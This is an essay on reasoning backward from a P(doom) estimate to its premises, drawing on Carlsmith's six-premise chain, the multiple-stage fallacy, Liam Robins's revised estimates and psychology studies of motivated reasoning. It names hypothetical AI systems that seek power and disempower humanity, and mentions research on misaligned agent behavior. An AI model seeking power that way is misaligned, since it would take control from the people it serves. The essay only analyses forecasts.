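# Reasoning backward from an estimate of AI catastrophe to its premises

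## How an estimate of AI catastrophe is connected to its premises

People who study or argue about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe for humanity, informally called P(doom). The meaning of "doom" varies by speaker, but it usually includes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or the collapse of civilization. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). Each estimate depends on a person's own judgment of questions such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

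Suppose someone gives six reasons for estimating a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. She may have reached the estimate by weighing those reasons, or she may have held it for years and worked out the reasons when somebody asked for them. The order in which she presents the reasons and the estimate is poor evidence of which came first, because people usually put reasons before conclusions in an argument.

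A person's bottom-line estimate is the figure she gives directly, and its premises are the claims she offers in support of it. Researchers can identify premises in detail without learning how they connect to the estimate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, including ones the speakers never stated. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. But the study covers the reasoning people express, and the researchers say this may differ from the private reasoning that produced the opinion.

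### Multiplying along a chain of premises

A P(doom) is a subjective probability. It measures one person's confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, since there is no large set of similar planets on which to count how often catastrophes happen. A P(doom) of 5% means roughly that the person is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one marked ticket from a bag of twenty.

Premises usually come with conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the confidence a person should have in B on the supposition that A is true. To get the probability that both are true, one multiplies: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same rule extends to a chain of any length, as long as each link supposes all the earlier ones:

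P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The chain has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand what holding power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
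| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
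| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic cut in what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the implied estimate of catastrophe, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Other reviewers have given very different probabilities for the same premises. The 40% on the fifth premise is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, and a forecaster who fails to imagine that world properly will give too low a figure. Critics say that long chains of premises generally tend to produce estimates that are too low, and they call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

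An implied estimate and a bottom-line estimate can differ without being inconsistent. The product of the premises' probabilities covers only futures in which all six premises hold, and catastrophe could happen in other ways, such as through systems that people build out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind that day. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a "double-digit" probability without specifying a time frame.

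In the report, Carlsmith writes that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises was false. He is predicting that his worry depends on the premises. That prediction could be right, but the six numbers don't confirm it.

### Three people who give the same answers

Imagine three people who fill in Carlsmith's table with exactly his figures and who, when asked directly, all say 5%.

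Forward inference is forming or changing an overall estimate because of what one believes about the premises. For example, Farah read about six premises and wrote down a probability for each before she had any overall view. She then multiplied the probabilities and adopted the result as her estimate.

For years, Bruno has put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, a figure he picked up from colleagues whose judgment he respects. When he estimates the probability of each premise for a survey, his first guesses include 70% for the third and 70% for the fifth, and the product of all his guesses is 16%. That looks wrong to him, so he reconsiders both, decides he was too pessimistic, and lowers each to 40%, which brings the product down to 5%. Bruno has made a backward inference, because he changed his beliefs about the premises on the basis of his overall estimate. This could be reasonable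 if his colleagues know the subject well, since their 5% would then be evidence, and guesses that conflict with it may deserve a second look.

Dina has never multiplied anything. She is a calm person who thinks most dangers are real and few of them are large, and she would say much the same about pandemics or nuclear war. Each of the six questions gets a moderate answer from her, and so does the question about catastrophe. Neither answer influenced the other. Both came from a disposition, a lasting trait or outlook that shapes the premises and the bottom-line estimate separately. (That her six answers multiply to exactly 5% is luck, and a real Dina would only come close.)

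"Backward inference" is unrelated to "reverse inference" in brain imaging. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) explains that reverse inference means guessing what a person is thinking or feeling from which brain regions are active.

Real people will mostly be mixtures. A commenter on an essay about this problem, which I discuss below, described a conclusion that a person has only "pencilled in".

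In the commenter's example, a person pencils in an estimate of 65, would reach 45 after an unbiased look at the arguments, and ends at 55. The initial estimate biased how the person assessed the arguments, but the arguments still lowered the estimate.

### Estimates that people revised from the number backward

Some forecasters have described starting from the estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier calculation from eleven claims, any one of which would rule out doom if true. It gave a probability of doom of about 37.5%. This "seemed far too high", so the writer lowered it to 3.38% because of three considerations outside the model, including the much lower estimates of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). A year later the writer called this discounting a mistake, dropped two of the considerations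 and gave the third less weight. The probability calculated from the claims had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%, but the published estimate rose fivefold, to 17.42%, mostly because the discount was smaller.

This differs somewhat from Bruno's case, because the writer did not change the eleven probabilities to lower the first estimate. But the writer did look for further reasons because that estimate seemed "too high." Some of those reasons were good, and the writer still gives the superforecasters a weight of 60%. The essay gives no way to tell whether the writer would have searched for them if the eleven probabilities had multiplied to 3%.

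Carlsmith also started from the conclusion when he revised his own estimate. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023) explains that the 5%, together with the 65% for the first premise, implied about a 92% chance of coming through safely if the relevant systems were built (5.1 divided by 65 is about 8%). On reflection, he expected to be "more than 8% scared" when facing such machines. This explanation relies on a forecast of his own later judgment and does not identify an error in any particular premise. He trusts that later judgment because his later self will have seen more.

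At least one premise must still change for the chain to produce the new number. If the first premise stays at 65%, the other five must multiply to about 15% for the total to reach 10%. Raising the third premise from 40% to 78% would do this, and so would raising the third and fifth to 56% each. A person who works backward from a number therefore has plenty of freedom in choosing the premises, and someone who sees only the finished table cannot tell that the premises were chosen to fit the number.

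The same essay gives an arithmetic check on such changes. A coherent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 5% can therefore give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, since a 60% chance would make the average at least 6%. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it. He wonders whether he had received strong enough evidence to justify that, and says he may have been wrong the first time.

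People who already hold a high estimate have the opposite problem when a chain of premises gives them a low one. Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) describes two responses to the low numbers that decompositions like Carlsmith's tend to produce. People can decide that the method is biased and correct for it, or accept that catastrophe requires several separate things to go wrong. Sempere is uneasy about people who only ever do the first, and suggests giving some probability to each. This unease seems only partly justified to me, since a biased method does need correcting.

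 The trouble comes when the correction depends on whether the answer was welcome.

### Yudkowsky's bottom line

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *The Bottom Line* (2007), which drew the comment about pencilled-in figures, is a well-known statement of the worry about conclusions that come before their arguments. Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs give imperfect evidence of which box it is. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B, leaving out those that favor A.

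The value of that bottom line as evidence depends on how much more often the arguer would write "B" when the diamond is in B than when it is in A. If the bids have nothing to do with what is in the boxes, the arguer is equally likely to write "B" in either case, and reading the conclusion should not change anyone's view of where the diamond is. The conclusion's value as evidence was fixed when the arguer wrote it, so adding signs above it afterward does not change that value, however many there are and however well they fit together.

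Yudkowsky contrasts this with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. The number is informative because the inquirer would have written a different one if the signs had been different.

Applied to AI, the argument is a reason not to count Bruno's six premises as support for his 5%, but it doesn't show that the estimate is bad or that the premises are false. If he took the 5% from well-informed colleagues, it is as reliable as their judgment, and the premises he fitted to it afterward add nothing. The premises may still be informative, just as the blue stamp really is on box B, whoever mentions it, and a listener can learn from it while allowing for the signs the arguer left out. Yudkowsky meant the essay mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. He cautions against using it to dismiss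 opponents, because even if the cleverest arguer in the world says that the sun is shining, "it is still probably daytime."

Applying the argument to anyone else also requires knowing whether that person reached the conclusion before the reasons. In the comments under *The Bottom Line*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion first, and observed that newspapers and academic journals do little to provide such evidence. One reply proposed looking at the author's record of accuracy, at incentives for bias, and at spot checks for omitted evidence. These are sensible tests of whether to trust an author, but they don't reveal which came first, because an honest person with a good record may still have started from the estimate.

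### Why the direction matters

If new research persuades Farah, Bruno and Dina to lower their probability for the fifth premise from 40% to 20%, the implied estimate halves to 2.6%. Farah lowers her bottom-line estimate to match. Bruno feels sure that 5% is about right, so he reconsiders the third premise and finds that 80% now seems more reasonable than 40%, which restores the old total. Dina accepts the 20% but still says 5% when asked about catastrophe, because that answer never came from the premises.

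Much public argument about AI assumes that everyone, like Farah, derives their estimate from their premises. Opponents look for the premise on which they disagree and present evidence about it, expecting the estimate to change accordingly. Koçak and colleagues make a more careful claim than most, that finding the disputed premises can help observers and policymakers even where it doesn't help the disputants. A bystander with no settled view may indeed base an estimate on the premises. But if a premise of Bruno's is refuted, he changes another entry in the table to keep his 5%, so it would be more productive to discuss where he got that number.

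The direction of reasoning also affects how strong the evidence is when several premises agree. Suppose a listener starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears a speaker say that timelines are short, that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) is hard, and that governments are unprepared. If each judgment was reached separately and would double the odds of catastrophe, together they would raise the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30%. But if the speaker derived all three from one prior conviction, or if a gloomy temperament influenced all three, they are in effect a single judgment, which would raise the odds only to 2 to 19, a little under 10%.

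The same caution applies to agreement between different versions of an argument. In an appendix, Carlsmith recasts the six premises as three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. The match is therefore a check on his arithmetic and consistency, but hardly an independent estimate of the risk. Agreement between people can be equally weak evidence. Carlsmith notes that the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with most are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and he expects this to affect his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

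## Telling rational revision of premises from rationalization

Bruno lowered the probabilities of two of his premises because their product conflicted with a figure he trusted more. Probability theory allows this. Evidence about a conclusion should change the probabilities of its premises, and vice versa. Even Farah, who built her estimate from the premises up, will sometimes have to reason backward.

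### A worked example with two premises

Suppose Farah is considering a shorter argument. Premise A is that companies will build AI capable of overpowering humanity. Premise B is that this AI will do so. She gives A 60% and B 50% given A, so the conclusion "A and B" gets 30%. Then a forecaster she has good reason to trust tells her that no takeover will happen. Farah thinks the forecaster is five times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so the testimony counts 5 to 1 against the conclusion.

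To update, she lists the three scenarios, multiplies the probability of each no-takeover scenario by five, and rescales all three so they again total 100%.

| What happens | Before | Weight after the testimony | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: takeover | 30% | 30 × 1 = 30 | 7.9% |
| A but not B: companies build the AI, no takeover | 30% | 30 × 5 = 150 | 39.5% |
| Not A: companies never build it | 40% | 40 × 5 = 200 | 52.6% |

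The probability of the conclusion falls from 30% to about 8%. A is true in the top two rows, so its probability falls from 60% to about 47%. The probability of B given A is the top row's share of those two rows, 30 out of 180, so it falls from 50% to about 17%.

B falls much further than A because, if A is true, B alone settles whether there is a takeover. The testimony therefore counts against B at full strength and lowers the odds of B from even to 1 to 5. It is weaker evidence against A, because the forecaster could be right about the takeover even if companies build the AI. Farah had expected half of the worlds with such AI to be safe. The testimony is on average three times as likely across all the worlds with such AI as it is in a takeover. It is five times as likely in the worlds without such AI, so it counts only 5 to 3 against A.

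This assumes the forecaster's statement depends only on whether a takeover happens. If the forecaster had added that AI progress is about to stall, A should have fallen more.

The same arithmetic shows what Bruno should have done. Suppose that without his colleagues he would believe his first guesses, which multiplied to 16%, and that their judgment is good enough to justify 5%. Their judgment is then evidence of about 3.4 to 1 against catastrophe.

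| Premise | Bruno's first guess | After evidence about the conclusion alone | What Bruno wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful systems become possible | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 70% | 43% | 40% |
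| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Bruno got the fifth premise about right. But he cut the third far too much, and he left the fourth alone when it should have dropped by 15 points. He could defend this if his colleagues had also told him why they think safe systems will be fairly easy to build. Otherwise, his good reason for lowering the total didn't justify taking so much of the reduction from the third premise. His new belief about the difficulty of alignment is partly made up, even if the 5% is sound.

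### Moore's pencil

Philosophers say that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Both start from "if P then Q", but modus ponens adds "P" and concludes "Q", while modus tollens adds "not Q" and concludes "not P". So two people can agree that a set of premises implies catastrophe, and one will conclude that catastrophe is coming while the other concludes that a premise is false. Both inferences are valid, so which person is right depends on whether the premises deserve more confidence than the denial of the conclusion.

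The English philosopher G. E. Moore used modus tollens against skeptics who argued that nobody can know whether physical objects exist. He replied that he knew he was holding a pencil. He was more certain of this than of any premise in the skeptics' argument, so he concluded that one of the premises had to be wrong, even if he couldn't say which.

People who find an estimate of AI risk absurd are often tempted to answer as Moore did. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls the 5% estimate "much too low" near the start, but then sets out to find the particular points of disagreement. This extra work is necessary because nobody can observe the year 2070, whereas Moore could see and feel the pencil, so his certainty didn't depend on the argument he was rejecting.

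Most people who notice a conflict between their premises and their conclusion adjust both a little. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In ethics, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they agree. Rawls excluded judgments that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Without a similar filter, a forecaster could settle on a stable set of numbers because she is afraid or because her salary depends on it.

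### When backward inference is legitimate

Backward inference is rational when a person has evidence for the conclusion that does not come from the premises she is revising. If those premises are her only support, she is counting them twice. Support is evidence only if she would be less likely to have it if the conclusion were false, and she is rationalizing if she relies on support she would have had either way.

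Deferring to forecasters can meet this condition, because those with good records have shown that their predictions depend on what will happen. Their judgment adds less if they formed it by reading the same six premises, and a good record on near-term questions may not mean they can forecast human extinction well.

A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, can also be a rational ground for revising a premise, but only if the person chooses the comparison before seeing which answer it gives. Warnings about AI could be compared with failed doomsday prophecies or with leading scientists' warnings about their own fields, and someone who tries both and keeps the more comfortable answer has learned very little.

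Dread is usually a poor reason to revise a premise. A person who would be just as afraid of harmless machines as of dangerous ones can't learn from the fear whether the machines are dangerous. Carlsmith's appeal to his own future fear is a better reason, since that fear would respond to evidence. The feeling that something so terrible can't happen lowers the estimate, but it is uninformative for the same reason as plain dread.

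Group loyalty is hard to distinguish from reasonable trust because the two often occur together. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, treat protecting one's place in a group as a separate motive from wanting to keep a particular belief. Someone could easily say 5% both because 20% would embarrass her in front of her colleagues and because those colleagues have been right before, but only the second reason gives her some evidence for 5%.

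Financial interest is a simpler case. An engineer whose shares would lose value if governments took AI risk seriously has a reason to want a low estimate whether the risk is low or high. Her interest therefore can't help justify a low estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

### Trusting a direct estimate over a product

The multiple-stage fallacy is a different reason to overrule one's premises, because multiplying their probabilities may be a bad way to reach an estimate. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* recounts the standard example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. That multiplies to a little under 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave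 him 75%.

Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, attributes it to three habits. People don't change their picture of the world enough when they suppose that the early stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every stage they add lowers the product.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds all three in a 2.6% estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger listed five ways humanity might escape misaligned AI and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones had failed. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said the probabilities were explicitly conditional. Harms replies that someone can call a probability conditional without having properly imagined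 the condition.

Harms also gives a parody in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 gives survival that year a reasonable-sounding 99%, and does the same for every other year. Humanity's chance of lasting the century is then 37%, and the risk of catastrophe is 63%. Timid probabilities produce a high risk this time because survival is the outcome split into stages, and the bias works against whichever outcome a person splits up. Lists of alternatives can mislead too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the mirror image of the fallacy, in which small overestimates of the probabilities of several events can add up to a large overestimate of the probability that at least one occurs.

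Yudkowsky advises against multiplying the probabilities of stages. Carlsmith disagrees, because forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do depend on many conditions. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about the conjunction fallacy, in which people forget to multiply at all.

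Carlsmith has the stronger argument, at least against a complete ban. Silver mistakenly gave 50% to stages that deserved 80% or 90% once Trump had reached them, and readers could spot the mistake because he had written the stages down. The risk of the fallacy can still justify giving a direct estimate some weight against the product of the premises' probabilities, but only if the direct estimate draws on something the premises leave out.

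### From 37.5% to 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University in 2025, raised his published estimate fivefold in a year. He thought the result of his premises was "far too high", whereas the multiple-stage fallacy, if it had any effect on his list of eleven obstacles to doom, probably made the result too low. Readers can check his steps one at a time in his posts and a recorded debate.

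| Version | From the eleven claims | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First post, 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | 2.76% |
| Updated post, 23 June 2025 | about 37.5% | 3.38% |
| End of the debate, 2025 | about 38% | 8% |
| New post, 2026 | 42.22% | 17.42% |

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, multiplied the result of the eleven claims by three further numbers: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were not behaving as if they expected a catastrophe. He called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, and Robins multiplied the probability. A commenter pointed out that, because the three numbers multiply to 0.09, his final estimate could never have exceeded 9%, even if he had been certain of doom on every one of the eleven questions. Applied to the odds,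 the same factors would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%.

The small rise from 2.76% to 3.38% looks like ordinary forward inference. Robins had put the probability that AI would be aligned with human interests by default at 40%. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that he lowered this to 15% after reading a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behavior in AI agents. That change appears to account for the higher result from the eleven claims, and the final estimate rose in proportion.

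The three cuts should be judged separately. On failed prophecies, Shapira asked what people would have observed by now if humanity were going to die out in 2027. They would have observed no extinction, just as they would if humanity were going to survive. Robins conceded that the factor wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, and he dropped it in 2026. He may have conceded slightly too much, because his original list of failed predictions included Malthusian ones and the inevitable rise of global totalitarianism. Either could have come true and left plenty of people alive to notice, so their failure is some evidence that prophets of doom tend to be wrong.

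The superforecasters' opinion was real evidence from outside the premises, though Robins overstated it. The 0.12% that he first relied on was the average in a 2023 study, and a commenter noted that the study had deliberately sought out forecasters who were skeptical of AI risk. A low average was likely in that group whatever other superforecasters thought. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins uses a newer survey with a median of 0.88% by 2050, for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. He also trusts superforecasters less than before, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. His new figure is a weighted average:

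0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights changes the result a great deal, to about 5%.

The argument from insiders was the weakest of the three. In 2025 Robins reasoned that developers who expected AI to kill them would stop building it. A year later he wrote that they might continue anyway, because they may think the benefits are worth the risk or be unable to stop while their rivals carry on. If developers would continue whether or not they expected AI to kill them, their continuing is no evidence of safety. Robins was also responding to news. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace progress, so he could no longer rely on insiders' silence.

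It is harder to say whether the original cuts were rationalizations. Before doing any calculation, Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, a range he had reached "mostly through vibes". His result of 2.76% is close to the middle of that range. He himself said readers should be suspicious of this, and promised that he had not set out to confirm what he already thought. One commenter guessed that he would have chosen different factors if the eleven claims had given a different result. When Shapira raised the coincidence, Robins answered that he had already been thinking about the three considerations, and that they had produced his intuition of 3%.

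This is possible, and the debate contains a rough test. Under questioning, Robins weakened the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised the calculated estimate to 8%. His intuition should have risen too if the considerations had produced it. He put his gut feeling at about 5%, but described this as what he had felt before the discussion, so it's unclear whether it had changed.

Robins's 2026 revision looks less like fitting premises to a conclusion. While his overall estimate was rising, he became more optimistic about one of the claims, that people would catch a misaligned AI in time, because a series of alarming but survivable incidents had made governments and companies pay attention. Someone choosing premises to justify a higher estimate would have had little reason to make that change.

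The strongest complaint about the 2025 version is that Robins looked for outside considerations after getting an unwelcome result. Shapira objected that a little brainstorming would have turned up other factors that raised the estimate again. Even if all the evidence found is good, the total will be biased if the search stops as soon as the number feels right. Robins could have avoided this by writing down his adjustments before he multiplied anything.

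### How motivated and Bayesian reasoning reach the same belief

Robins and his critics could argue about his motives indefinitely, because motivated and unmotivated people can reach identical beliefs. Druckman and McGrath illustrate this with two climate skeptics who read a scientific report on human-caused warming and an article calling it a hoax. One dismisses the report because she wants to stay a skeptic. The other wants the truth but has little trust in scientists and a lot in the outlet that published the article. Both remain skeptics. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits either explanation, but they don't infer that motivated reasoning is rare.

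Trusting a source less because its conclusion is unwelcome doesn't prove bias. Suppose Dina, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, consults a panel she has never heard of. She thinks the panel is either right nine times in ten or no better than a coin toss, and she considers the two equally likely. If it predicts safety, Bayes' rule raises her confidence that the panel is accurate from 50% to 63%. If it predicts catastrophe, her confidence should fall to 22%. Someone who saw only these ratings would accuse her of favoring panels that agree with her. But a prediction of catastrophe should also raise her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 11%.

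Jonathan Koehler made this kind of argument in 1993, after finding that scientists rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their existing beliefs. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a faulty study, so some of this preference may be rational. Andrew Little's 2025 model of distorted beliefs formalizes the equivalence. Under Druckman and McGrath's stricter standard, people seeking accuracy don't let the belief in question affect how they assess the evidence. Dina would fail that test even though she made no mistake, which suggests the standard is too strict when the quality of a source is uncertain.

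To tell rational revision from rationalization, a researcher needs to know what a person believed beforehand, how reliable she thought the source was, and what she believed afterward. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) collected all three in *Bayesian or biased?*. Their American participants gave a probability for each of 16 political claims. After each claim they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three, and later they gave their probabilities again. Someone who starts at 60% should go to 75% after TRUE and to 43% after FALSE. A politically biased participant would move too far when the signal suited her party, or not far enough when it didn't. In a second study, the researchers also measured how informative participants thought the signals were. Participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer and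 showed little sign of being more biased toward their own side.

Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs instead of relying on ratings of the evidence, which matters because people can discount a source and still learn from it, as Dina did. They cite a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were unusually critical of research linking coffee to a disease, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of getting it.

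In Bruno's case, the missing observation is how much he trusted his colleagues before he learned their views on AI. A researcher who knew this could work out how much an estimate of 5% or 40% from them should move him. His trust in them afterward could reasonably depend somewhat on which estimate they gave. But if he accepted 5% and entirely dismissed 40%, a low opinion of his colleagues could not explain both responses.

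Another approach is to change the motive and keep the information the same. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues on a 2007 American energy law, in which participants read that Democrats had endorsed the law, read that Republicans had, or read neither statement. Participants who were told they would have to justify their position on the law ignored the endorsements. Without that instruction, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. Some of them may have been expressing party loyalty rather than their actual beliefs. Michael Thaler's experiment on political news reduces this problem by paying participants for accuracy. To adapt the approach to AI, someone could ask Bruno to prepare to defend his third premise to an engineer who knows the subject, and see whether he still puts it at 40%.

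## How a settled conclusion changes judgments of its premises

Bruno knew he was changing two premises to fit his 5%. Psychologists have found that people also change how they judge arguments to fit a conclusion without intending to, and often without noticing. One explanation is that a conclusion and its premises support each other in a network of beliefs. Another is that people accept somewhat less plausible views to keep a belief they care about.

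### Beliefs that support each other

In a constraint satisfaction model, each claim a person is considering is a unit in a network. Each unit has an activation, a number representing how strongly the person accepts the claim. Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join rivals. The links run both ways, so if "alignment is hard" raises the activation of "AI will cause a catastrophe", the second claim also raises the activation of the first. A computer repeatedly updates each unit's activation based on the activations of the units linked to it, until they stop changing. One group of mutually supporting claims usually ends up with high activations, and its rivals with low ones.

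Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace the idea to theories of cognitive consistency in social psychology. Those theories never produced a general account of how people form attitudes and make decisions, but network models later revived them by showing how a large set of beliefs could become consistent.

### The Quest libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with an invented lawsuit. A software company called Quest goes bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posts a pessimistic message about it online, and it sues him for libel. The two sides disagree about six things:

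- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the bankruptcy
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company rule
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Before hearing about Quest, students rated similar arguments in separate short scenarios, on a scale from −5 to 5. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The main analysis of the first experiment covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. On a combined score where positive numbers favor Quest, the first group rose from 0.37 to 1.42 and the second fell from −0.20 to −1.56. Ratings on all six points moved toward the verdict. Three quarters of the students chose one of the top two levels of confidence, although the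 case had divided them almost evenly.

Students' judgments of the arguments also became more correlated. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict, only 2 were significantly positive at the start, but 20 were at the end. At first, students who thought the Internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it also resembled a telephone system. By the end, students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other, with a correlation of −0.65.

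Holyoak and Simon then simulated one imaginary student. Before the case, the units had only weak links to background knowledge, and their activations ranged from −0.28 to 0.18. To represent reading the case, the researchers added a positive link between each argument and the verdict it supported, a negative link between opposing arguments, and a stronger negative link between the two verdicts. After 50 rounds of updating, the verdict for Smith had an activation of 0.92, and activations were high for every argument for Smith and low for every argument for Quest. This result started from a slight dislike of Internet regulation. Because the updating is partly random, some runs with the same links end in a verdict for Quest. The simulation shows only that such a network can produce the pattern, since the researchers chose the links themselves and did not try to match the students' exact ratings.

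### Shifts before the verdict

Holyoak and Simon tested whether people change their assessments of the arguments only after reaching a verdict, to justify it. They told some of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before giving a verdict, and had them state a preliminary leaning and rate the arguments in the meantime. Nearly all of the shift in their assessments had already occurred by then.

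Stating a leaning might commit people to a side, however. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested this in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* by having half of their 50 students rate the arguments before anyone asked which way they leaned. The ratings shifted before students committed to a verdict. In further experiments, the ratings shifted even when students were told only to memorize or understand the case.

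People can change their conclusion without changing how they judge the arguments. Six of Holyoak and Simon's students switched sides after stating a leaning, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. In their final ratings, the three who switched to Quest favored its arguments, but the three who switched to Smith still favored Quest's arguments too. Three people are too few to support a general claim.

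### Changing one argument to see whether others follow

Because the students chose their own verdicts, these results don't fully establish that they reasoned backward from verdict to arguments. A student could have reassessed each argument after reading the whole case, then reasoned forward to a verdict.

Holyoak and Simon's third experiment is stronger evidence because it randomly varied one part of the case. Of 64 students, half read that Smith had a history of honest criticism of companies, and half that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. This difference affected judgments of his motive, as directly intended, but it also affected the verdict. Of those who read about the honest Smith, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% of those who read about the dishonest one. The two groups' ratings of the arguments other than Smith's motive also diverged, from 0.01 and −0.27 at the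 start to −0.71 and 0.93 at the end.

Simon and colleagues later described this as a shift in all the other inferences, including some barely related to Smith's character, but the individual results only partly support that description. Students who read that Smith was dishonest were clearly more likely to think that his message was unfounded, that it caused the bankruptcy and that he broke the company rule. The differences on regulating speech and on the newspaper comparison were not statistically significant (p = .28 and .12). Those two results would have been the most informative, because Smith's dishonesty is a sensible reason to doubt his account of events but has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper.

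Holyoak and Simon considered whether students simply found a dishonest Smith less credible. They compared statistical models in which his character affected several arguments directly with one in which it affected his motive, then the verdict, and only then the other arguments. The model that ran through the verdict fitted the data modestly better, scoring .90 against .85 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Its score rose to .98 after the researchers added a connection between two of the arguments, but the rival models didn't include that connection. The comparison favors backward inference but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

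The same students also judged a second case, about whether an Internet company's profits were due to its employees or to its new computers. Smith's character appeared to shift even this judgment by about half a standard deviation. The researchers explained this with a six-step chain that included the newspaper comparison. But they estimated the effect of the whole chain at only .04, while the observed difference corresponds to a correlation of about .25, so most of the difference must have come from something else, quite possibly chance.

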